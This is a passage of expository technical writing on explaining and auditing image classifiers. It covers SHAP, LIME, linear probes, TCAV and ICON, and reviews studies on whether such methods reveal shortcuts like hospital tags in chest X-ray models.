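LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced them with a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join the team, across every order in which the players could join. In SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output.

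A hypothetical network estimates the probability of pneumonia from two features, a tag and an opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung). Its output is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with only the tag, 0.3 with only the opacity and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Tag adds | Opacity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Opacity first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

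The tag gets 0.55 and the opacity 0.25. These add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. For *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

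Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores add up to the change in output, as above; a missing feature gets a score of zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

Twenty features form more than a million sets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the scores from a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, works like LIME but weights the copies so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Other weights give slightly different scores. If hiding a feature halves a copy's weight, LIME's linear fit to the four outputs above gives the tag 0.57 and the opacity 0.27. Their sum before rounding is 0.83 instead of 0.8.

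The scores correctly show that this network relies more on the tag than on the opacity. But the four outputs also include a counterfactual test that is easier to interpret, in which removing the tag lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3. The Shapley value averages this drop of 0.6 with the tag's effect in a patient without an opacity.

### What it means to hide a feature

Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so SHAP fills in values from other inputs. The choice of those inputs affects the scores, especially when features are correlated.

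The tag-only model from earlier outputs 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. Half of the patients are sick, and the tag is on 80% of sick patients' images and 20% of healthy patients' images, so the model's average output is 0.5. In this example, every sick patient has an opacity and no healthy patient does. The patient in question has both the tag and the opacity.

To hide the tag but keep the opacity, interventional SHAP replaces the patient's tag value with values from patients chosen at random. Half of them have a tag, so the average output is still 0.5. The tag then gets a score of 0.5 and the opacity gets 0, which is faithful to the model. Conditional SHAP takes the replacement values only from patients who also have an opacity. Of these, 80% have the tag, so the average output is 0.8. The tag then gets ((1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8))/2 = 0.35 and the opacity gets ((0.8 − 0.5) + (1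 − 1))/2 = 0.15. A radiologist would see the opacity listed as a reason for a decision that did not depend on it. If the tag and the opacity were perfectly correlated, their scores would be equal. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns of this effect.

The interventional version seems better for an audit, but it combines features from different patients. It might pair one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index, an impossible combination because height and weight determine the index. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be unrelated to the real patient, yet those outputs still affect the scores. LIME has a similar problem because it can replace the lungs in an X-ray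 with grey patches, which no real X-ray has.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replies that each version is meaningful in the right context. An audit is about the model, so the interventional version suits it better. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the conditional way, but Kernel SHAP normally uses the interventional version because it treats the features as independent to simplify the calculation.

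Kumar and colleagues also show that listing the same information twice can change the conditional scores. Suppose the four outputs in the earlier example came from the conditional version, and the auditor adds a ward code that always matches the tag. The tag, the ward code and the opacity now each get 0.27, whereas before the tag scored more than twice as high as the opacity. The model's output for every real patient is unchanged. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features together, which would keep the tag and its copy from splitting the credit.

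SHAP scores also depend on the comparison group, which plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. If the tag adds 0.5 to the output and half the comparison group has it, the tag's score for a tagged patient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the comparison group comes from a ward that tags everyone, the score is 0.

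The way a dataset records a feature can also change the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with coarser categories while keeping the classifier fixed. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test condition, the SHAP score for age changed substantially but the predicted class stayed the same. The overall ranking of features barely changed, so the problem mainly affects explanations of individual decisions.

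### Disagreement between methods

These choices help explain why methods often disagree about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on patches of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But on single pixels, integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.001 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

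A more recent study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found that SHAP and LIME agreed more about which features matter than about their order. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked only eleventh for SHAP.

When two methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report their baseline and how they define an absent feature along with the scores. An auditor still has to decide which explanation to act on. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one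 method had better theory or was newer, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide when looking for shortcuts, because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. In the tag-only example, a radiologist might well prefer the conditional scores because they give the opacity some credit.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines what people can conclude from attribution scores alone. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether changing the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray would change a model's output.

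The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to include models that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

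Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule guarantees at least a 90% chance of catching a model that uses the watermark, it cannot guarantee more than a 10% chance of clearing a model that ignores it. An auditor could match this by accusing 90% of models at random.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the watermark's brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the baseline images and is 0.5 in this X-ray. One model always outputs 0.5. Another outputs 0 for any brightness up to 0.4, rises steadily to 1 at a brightness of 0.6, and stays at 1 above that. Both models output 0.5 for this X-ray and average 0.5 over the baseline images, so every complete method gives the brightness a score of 0 in both cases. But raising the brightness from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the second model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues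 prove the general result similarly, by adjusting a model's behaviour far from the input until the score reaches any desired value.

Despite the theorem, the scores can reveal how a model behaves if the auditor knows that it is linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. The theorem does not cover LIME, whose scores need not add up in the required way. Nor does it cover a tag that is either present or absent, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. Auditors can also test the model directly. In one example, with ten watermark pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for a few suspected pixels.

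To test whether the theorem matters for trained networks in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effects of actually changing the features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about a tag that covers many pixels.

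Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other inputs, beyond what the model's output already shows. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees (models that apply a series of yes-or-no tests) of unlimited size, but informative for shallow ones. They suggest supplementing explanations with evidence that the model is simple or stable. They also cite research showing that people who provide explanations can deliberately manipulate them.

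### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* whether explanations merely rationalise a model's output. They call it explanatory inversion when a method scores a feature highly because the feature correlates with the output, even though it did not affect the output.

To test for this, Tan and colleagues trained models normally and then added a misleading feature to the test inputs. For example, one network learned to distinguish squares from circles, and the altered test images had a bright pixel in the corner whenever the shape was a square. The network could not have learned this clue in training, so they expected a good explanation to ignore it.

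They measured inversion with a score that runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

IS = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

*F* measures how well the attributions match the effect of hiding each feature. *R* measures how closely a feature's attribution follows the model's output when the researchers alter that feature. Adding the bright pixel raised the inversion score from 0.46 to 0.63 for SHAP and from 0.54 to 0.62 for LIME. The score also rose for every other combination of model and method they tested, though only slightly for LIME on text.

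This is weak evidence of rationalisation, for two reasons. In a test on a photograph of a dog, integrated gradients highlighted the added pixel. The method must give zero to a pixel that never affects the output, so this pixel probably had affected it, as with the unfamiliar watermarks, and highlighting it may have been right. The measure *R* also penalises good explanations. In a linear model with independent features, altering a feature changes its SHAP score by exactly as much as it changes the output. The score should behave this way, but *R* then takes its worst value.

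Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called Reproduce-by-Poking. It makes small changes to each feature that leave the output the same, then recomputes the attributions. If a feature's attribution changes by δ on average, the method divides the original attribution by 1 + λδ, where λ controls the strength of the correction. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.5, an attribution of 0.6 becomes 0.4.

The remedy lowered the inversion score in every normal test, for example from 0.46 to 0.14 for SHAP on the shapes. It gave less protection against the misleading features, reducing the extra inversion they caused by only 1.8 percentage points on average. In several cases, including LIME on the shapes, the extra inversion grew. The remedy also cannot recover a shortcut that the original explanation missed, because an attribution of zero stays at zero.

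## Testing a network for named concepts

Some of the properties an auditor worries about are not input features that an attribution method could score. A patient's sex affects a chest X-ray in many places at once, and the make of a scanner may leave no visible trace, so neither has a region that a heatmap could highlight. An auditor can instead look for these concepts (properties that people can name) in the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces for a given input. This requires both access to the inside of the network and an auditing dataset, which is a collection of inputs that people have labelled with the concepts.

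### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. The auditor runs the labelled images through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the layer's activations *a*. The probe then estimates the probability that an image has the concept as

P = σ(v · a + b)

where *v* contains a weight for each activation, *v* · *a* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The auditor fits *v* and *b* to some of the images and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. If the probe does much better than chance, the concept is decodable from that layer.

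*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out that no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. When a probe's accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the information has only become easier to extract. A linear probe can miss information that a layer stores in a more complicated form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones.

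A concept can be more or less decodable from a network. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* probed three chest X-ray networks for the patient's age. The probes' average error was 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age.

### Decodable concepts that a network does not use

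A concept can be decodable from a layer even if the network's output does not depend on the concept. One reason, given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a layer can carry leftover information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and then probed them for tense. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting values instead, a similar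 probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

A probe can also detect a concept that the network could not have learned to use in a diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, probed a disease-detection network for the patient's race and obtained an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. They got almost the same result (0.77 to 0.79) from a network trained only on everyday photographs, which had never learned to diagnose X-rays. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. They conclude that a positive probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a concept.

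Medical audits often treat decodability as a step towards bias. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, for example, presents its probe results under the heading "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this assumption on 230,697 X-rays. They took the activations of six general-purpose networks and subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from a given patient attribute. They then retrained a linear disease classifier on what remained and measured how much its AUC fell.

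| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | AUC lost in disease detection after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of the 24 attributes to decode, but removing it barely worsened disease detection. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, worsened detection the most. The strength of an attribute's association with a disease in the patients' records accounted for about half of the variation in how much detection worsened. Disease detection was more accurate for some racial groups than others, and removing race left this gap almost unchanged (0.071 before, 0.070 after).

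These losses do not directly measure what the original classifier used, because a retrained classifier can make up for a missing attribute with other features that correlate with it. The subtraction was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still recover sex from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.97.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test that brings in the network's output. They train a probe to separate examples of a concept from random images, and treat its weights *v*, scaled to length 1, as a direction. This is the concept activation vector. Moving an image's activations in this direction makes the image look more like the concept to the probe. The test, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a very small move also raises the network's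 score for a class:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here *a*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5, the average expected for a meaningless direction. The score ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises every output by a tiny amount gets a score of 1.

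Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ for the cloudiness of the lungs and a₂ for the brightness of the corner where a hospital puts its tag. The network's pneumonia score is 3a₁, so the tag does not affect it and its gradient is (3, 0). A probe can still detect the tag from a₂. If the probe's direction is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and TCAV correctly finds no positive effect.

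But the probe may learn a different direction. If a₂ is a noisy measure of the tag and the tag appears mostly on sick patients, cloudy lungs help predict the tag, so the most accurate probe uses both activations. If the probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 for every patient, and the TCAV score for the tag is 1 even though the network does not use it. Retraining the probe does not correct this as long as the tagged images contain more sick patients than the comparison images do.

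### Evidence on concept vectors

Been Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that classified photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The captions were correct in some training sets and partly or wholly random in others. To find out what each network had learned to use, the researchers measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. TCAV closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers, while people who judged the networks from heatmaps did barely better than chance. However, the researchers built the caption vectors from images in which they had scrambled everything except the caption. This broke the correlation between captions and objects, and it is hard to do the same for sex or scanner type.

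They also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high score. The score was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. An expert could judge whether a concept was relevant without interpreting pixels.

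Vectors often mix a concept with things that accompany it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", in a standard image network. For each concept, they then trained a second probe to recognise the first probe's false positives, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had classified as containing one. Although the second probes were trained without any examples of their concepts, they detected them with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes. Some of the false positives may have shown animals that resemble horses, so the second probes may not have relied on scenery alone. Still, a probe's accuracy does not reliably show whether its vector represents the intended concept.

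The choice of examples therefore matters. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that a vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, and that a vector trained on stripes at the left of an image can represent only stripes on the left. In a skin-cancer example, mixed concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret.

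As one remedy, Delzer and Bender recommend training the probe on images from a single class. If all the images show sick patients, the tag can no longer act as a sign of sickness. But it may still correlate with other concepts, such as age or the severity of the disease. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently when the correlation between pairs of concepts was at most about 0.5, and did worse at higher correlations.

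### How ICON divides the variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues argue in *ICON decomposition* (2026) that testing concepts one at a time causes many of these errors. Their method, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, which is the correct label for the network's task. It estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations across images each concept and the outcome explain after accounting for the others.

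The method starts with two tables that have a row for each image. *H* contains the layer's activations, and *C* contains the concepts and the outcome. After putting every column on the same scale, ICON uses partial least squares, a statistical technique for finding what two large tables have in common. It chooses a weighted mix of activations, *Hu*, and a weighted mix of concepts, *Cw*, that vary together as much as possible:

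maximise Cov(Hu, Cw), where u and w each have length 1

ICON then subtracts from each table what its own mix explains and searches what remains for another pair. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The mixes of activations are uncorrelated, so ICON can add up the variance they explain without counting any of it twice.

A mix may still contain several correlated concepts, and the data cannot determine which of them deserves the variance they share. ICON settles this with a rule called sequential allocation. It ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in the mix, then adds them to a regression in that order. Each concept receives only the variance that the concepts before it did not explain. The total share of concept *k* is

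Share(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the extra variance that concept *k* explains in the *i*-th mix of activations, and ‖γᵢ‖² measures how strongly the layer as a whole follows that mix. The shares of all the concepts and the outcome, plus an unexplained share, add up to 1.

The hospital example had two equally accurate models, the tag-only model and the lung model. This table shows the results of applying a probe and ICON to each model's output.

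| Model | Probe's accuracy for the tag | ICON: tag | ICON: disease | ICON: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lung | 68% | 0% | 36% | 64% |

The probe can predict the tag from the lung model's output only because the tag and the output both correlate with the disease. ICON ranks the disease first for this model, and once the disease is accounted for, the tag explains nothing more about the output.

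### ICON in simulations

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they controlled every cause. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts from a pool of 100, 85 of which had no effect on the images. They determined the correct answer by varying each cause in the simulator and measuring how much of a layer's variance it produced. They scored errors from 0 (exact agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement).

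The seven rival methods were linear probes, two versions of TCAV, and four standard measures of importance in a regression. The table compares ICON with the best of the seven at each layer.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among the seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

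Marginal R² is the variance that a concept explains by itself, and partial R² is the variance that a regression can no longer explain without it. ICON's main advantage was in ignoring irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave the irrelevant concept grew 8 to 12 times, while the importance that ICON gave it grew by at most a fifth.

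The comparison favours ICON somewhat, because the correct answers are shares of variance, which probes and TCAV do not try to measure. A concept can also account for much of a hidden layer's variance without affecting the network's decision. Two layers before the output, 72% to 84% of the true importance belonged to image features with no bearing on the task, compared with only 1% or 2% at the output. The output layer therefore best shows which concepts the network uses, and ordinary regression did slightly better than ICON there. That regression needs only the network's outputs and the concept labels, so an auditor could run it without access to the network's internals.

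### Skin cancer, binge drinking and brain age

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues inserted the image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network without this artifact and nine with it in 10% to 90% of the melanoma photographs. As the artifact became more common in training, the share of importance that ICON assigned to it at the output, out of the total for all the concepts and outcomes, rose from about 0% to 43%.

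They then audited the clean network on images in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it more as the correlation rose, up to 12%. The researchers assumed that the correct figure was zero because the network had never seen the artifact. That assumption is plausible but not certain, since unfamiliar watermarks affected the outputs of clean networks in the cat-and-dog experiment.

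ICON's most useful result comes from a network trained to tell from brain scans whether people binge drink at least weekly or never do. The researchers used about 6,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right 60.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to ICON, sex explained more of the output than any other concept, about 40% in the network they examined, and once sex was accounted for, drinking explained almost nothing more. A probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction as important too, so its results left open whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

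To check the result, Rane and colleagues trained another network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking did not correlate, and it was only 53.3% accurate. The correlation in the original sample was 0.23, so if about half of that sample were men, guessing from sex alone would have been right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original network. Neither the retraining nor this calculation requires an explanation of the network, but ICON singled out sex from 30 candidates.

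A second network estimated people's ages from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to true age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined, while the probe gave high scores to employment status and sex. For six of the eight highest-ranked concepts, including sex, the researchers built test sets in which the concept no longer correlated with age. The network's average error did not change significantly on any of them. They could not build such a set for employment status, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

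### What ICON leaves open

Sequential allocation reduces false alarms, but it can hide a shortcut. If the outcome ranks first, it is assigned the variance it shares with the shortcut. Rane and colleagues measured ICON's response to the learned microscope shortcut on images where the correlation was only 0.30. In the COVID-19 data, where the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis perfectly, no division of the variance could have separated the two. An auditor needs data in which the suspected concept and the outcome often occur without each other. Even then, ICON measures only correlations, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. Editing a concept in the activations and watching the output tests more directly whether the network uses that concept.

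ICON is linear, like probes and TCAV. If a layer stores a concept in a nonlinear form, ICON counts part of that concept in the unexplained share, along with everything the auditor did not list. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. In the brain-age network, it was about 22% even at the output, and ICON cannot determine how much of this came from missing concepts.

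The most serious limit is that someone must name each concept in advance and label hundreds of images with it. If the auditor in the hospital example does not list the tag, ICON gives identical results for the tag-only model and the lung model, which ignores the tag: 36% for the disease and 64% unexplained. The large unexplained share is a reason to keep looking, but it does not point to the tag.

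## Searching for a shortcut that nobody suspects

An auditor can use a heatmap without first naming a suspected shortcut, which concept tests and counterfactual tests require. Researchers came across the horse tag by studying a heatmap. But most demonstrations involve shortcuts that the researchers already knew about, and someone who knows what to look for can read much more into a heatmap than someone who doesn't.

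### Models with planted flaws

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who had not been told about them. The classifiers estimated a patient's age group from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To create each shortcut, the researchers added a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

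To prove that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class *j*. They added the signal and counted how often the answer changed to *j*:

Spurious score = P(model answers *j* with the signal | it did not answer *j* without the signal)

If pasting the tag onto 200 hand X-rays moves 180 of them into the marked class, the spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The spurious score is a counterfactual test repeated over many images. It can be computed without an explanation, but only by someone who knows the signal.

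They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- Known signal: the flawed model's heatmap of an image with the signal, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high value means that the method finds the signal.
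- Cause for concern: the flawed model's heatmap of an image without the signal, against the sound model's heatmap of the same image. A high value means that nothing in the flawed model's heatmap would alert an auditor.
- False alarm: the two models' heatmaps of an image with the signal. A high value means that the sound model looks as guilty as the flawed one.

These are the average similarities for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad, as before, averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

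| Comparison | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

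All four methods marked the tag fairly well when it was present, but not the blur. The size of the failure on blur is uncertain, because an appendix lists what seems to be the same comparison at 0.49 to 0.92. The methods also marked the tag for models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmap was closer to the ideal, tag-only heatmap for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks.

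### Heatmaps that differ for an unknown reason

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern comparison that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but their scores do not fit this conclusion well. Across the three tasks, every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which their own rule classes as weak similarity or only just above it. The flawed and sound models' heatmaps therefore differed, even on images without the tag. Guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, as expected from a method that hardly responds to a network's weights.

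The difference may have nothing to do with the tag. Two sound models that start training from different random weights can also produce different heatmaps, and the paper gives no similarity for such a pair. If two sound models also scored about 0.4, the figures would not be evidence of the flaw. Even if the tag did cause the difference, an auditor without a sound copy of the model would have to infer the tag from a heatmap of an image that doesn't contain it.

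The other explanations had a similar weakness. When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the bones and joints that a radiologist examines, the flawed and sound models' scores did not differ significantly.

They also tried influence functions, which explain a decision by identifying the training examples that most affected it. An influence function estimates how much the model's error on one test image would change if a given training image had counted slightly more in training. The auditor ranks the training images by this estimate and looks at the top few. If the test X-ray and the most influential training X-rays all have a tag, the auditor has a clue, but only after choosing a tagged X-ray and noticing the pattern. The flawed models also scored higher than the sound ones on a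 common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image, so they looked more sensible.

### The study of 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's answers. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

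| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the flawed model without a warning. Among those who were warned, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected it, and their scores included the spurious concept by name. The warning did not help the people who saw only the answers, and they rated the flawed model higher than the sound one.

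The explanations may still have had some effect. Unwarned participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 with either SmoothGrad or TCAV, one point below the sound model, while those who saw only the models' answers gave both a median of 4. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how large this effect was, and a neutral rating would probably not stop a hospital from using a model. The study also understates what a warned auditor can do, because participants could not edit the images. An auditor with access to the model could add the suspected signal and compute the spurious score.

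### Information that people cannot see

The heatmaps of flawed models may contain evidence of the flaw that people fail to recognise. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the human judge with a classifier. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on the mark and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks in each group to train the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network behind it was flawed. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

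The name comes from information theory. For a perfectly trained detector, the average error, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if flawed and sound networks produce the same range of explanations, and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. Real detectors fell too far short of this ideal for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

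The networks classified simple drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The marks were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. A third kind of explanation, concept extraction, reads concepts from the network's activations.

| Dataset and mark | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
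| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score was above 0.5. The most surprising results came from unmarked pictures from a class that had never appeared with the mark. In 3dshapes, a person could identify no sign of the flaw in the heatmaps of these pictures, yet the detector was right at least 98% of the time. In dSprites, it was right 59% to 69% of the time.

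Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier study's similarity measures. They drew some artificial heatmaps that showed the mark perfectly and others that were pure noise. The cause-for-concern comparison gave the two kinds almost the same value (0.991 and 0.996), while their own score separated them clearly (0.82 and 0.51). This supports the suspicion that the similarities of about 0.4 cannot show whether the heatmaps contained evidence of the tag.

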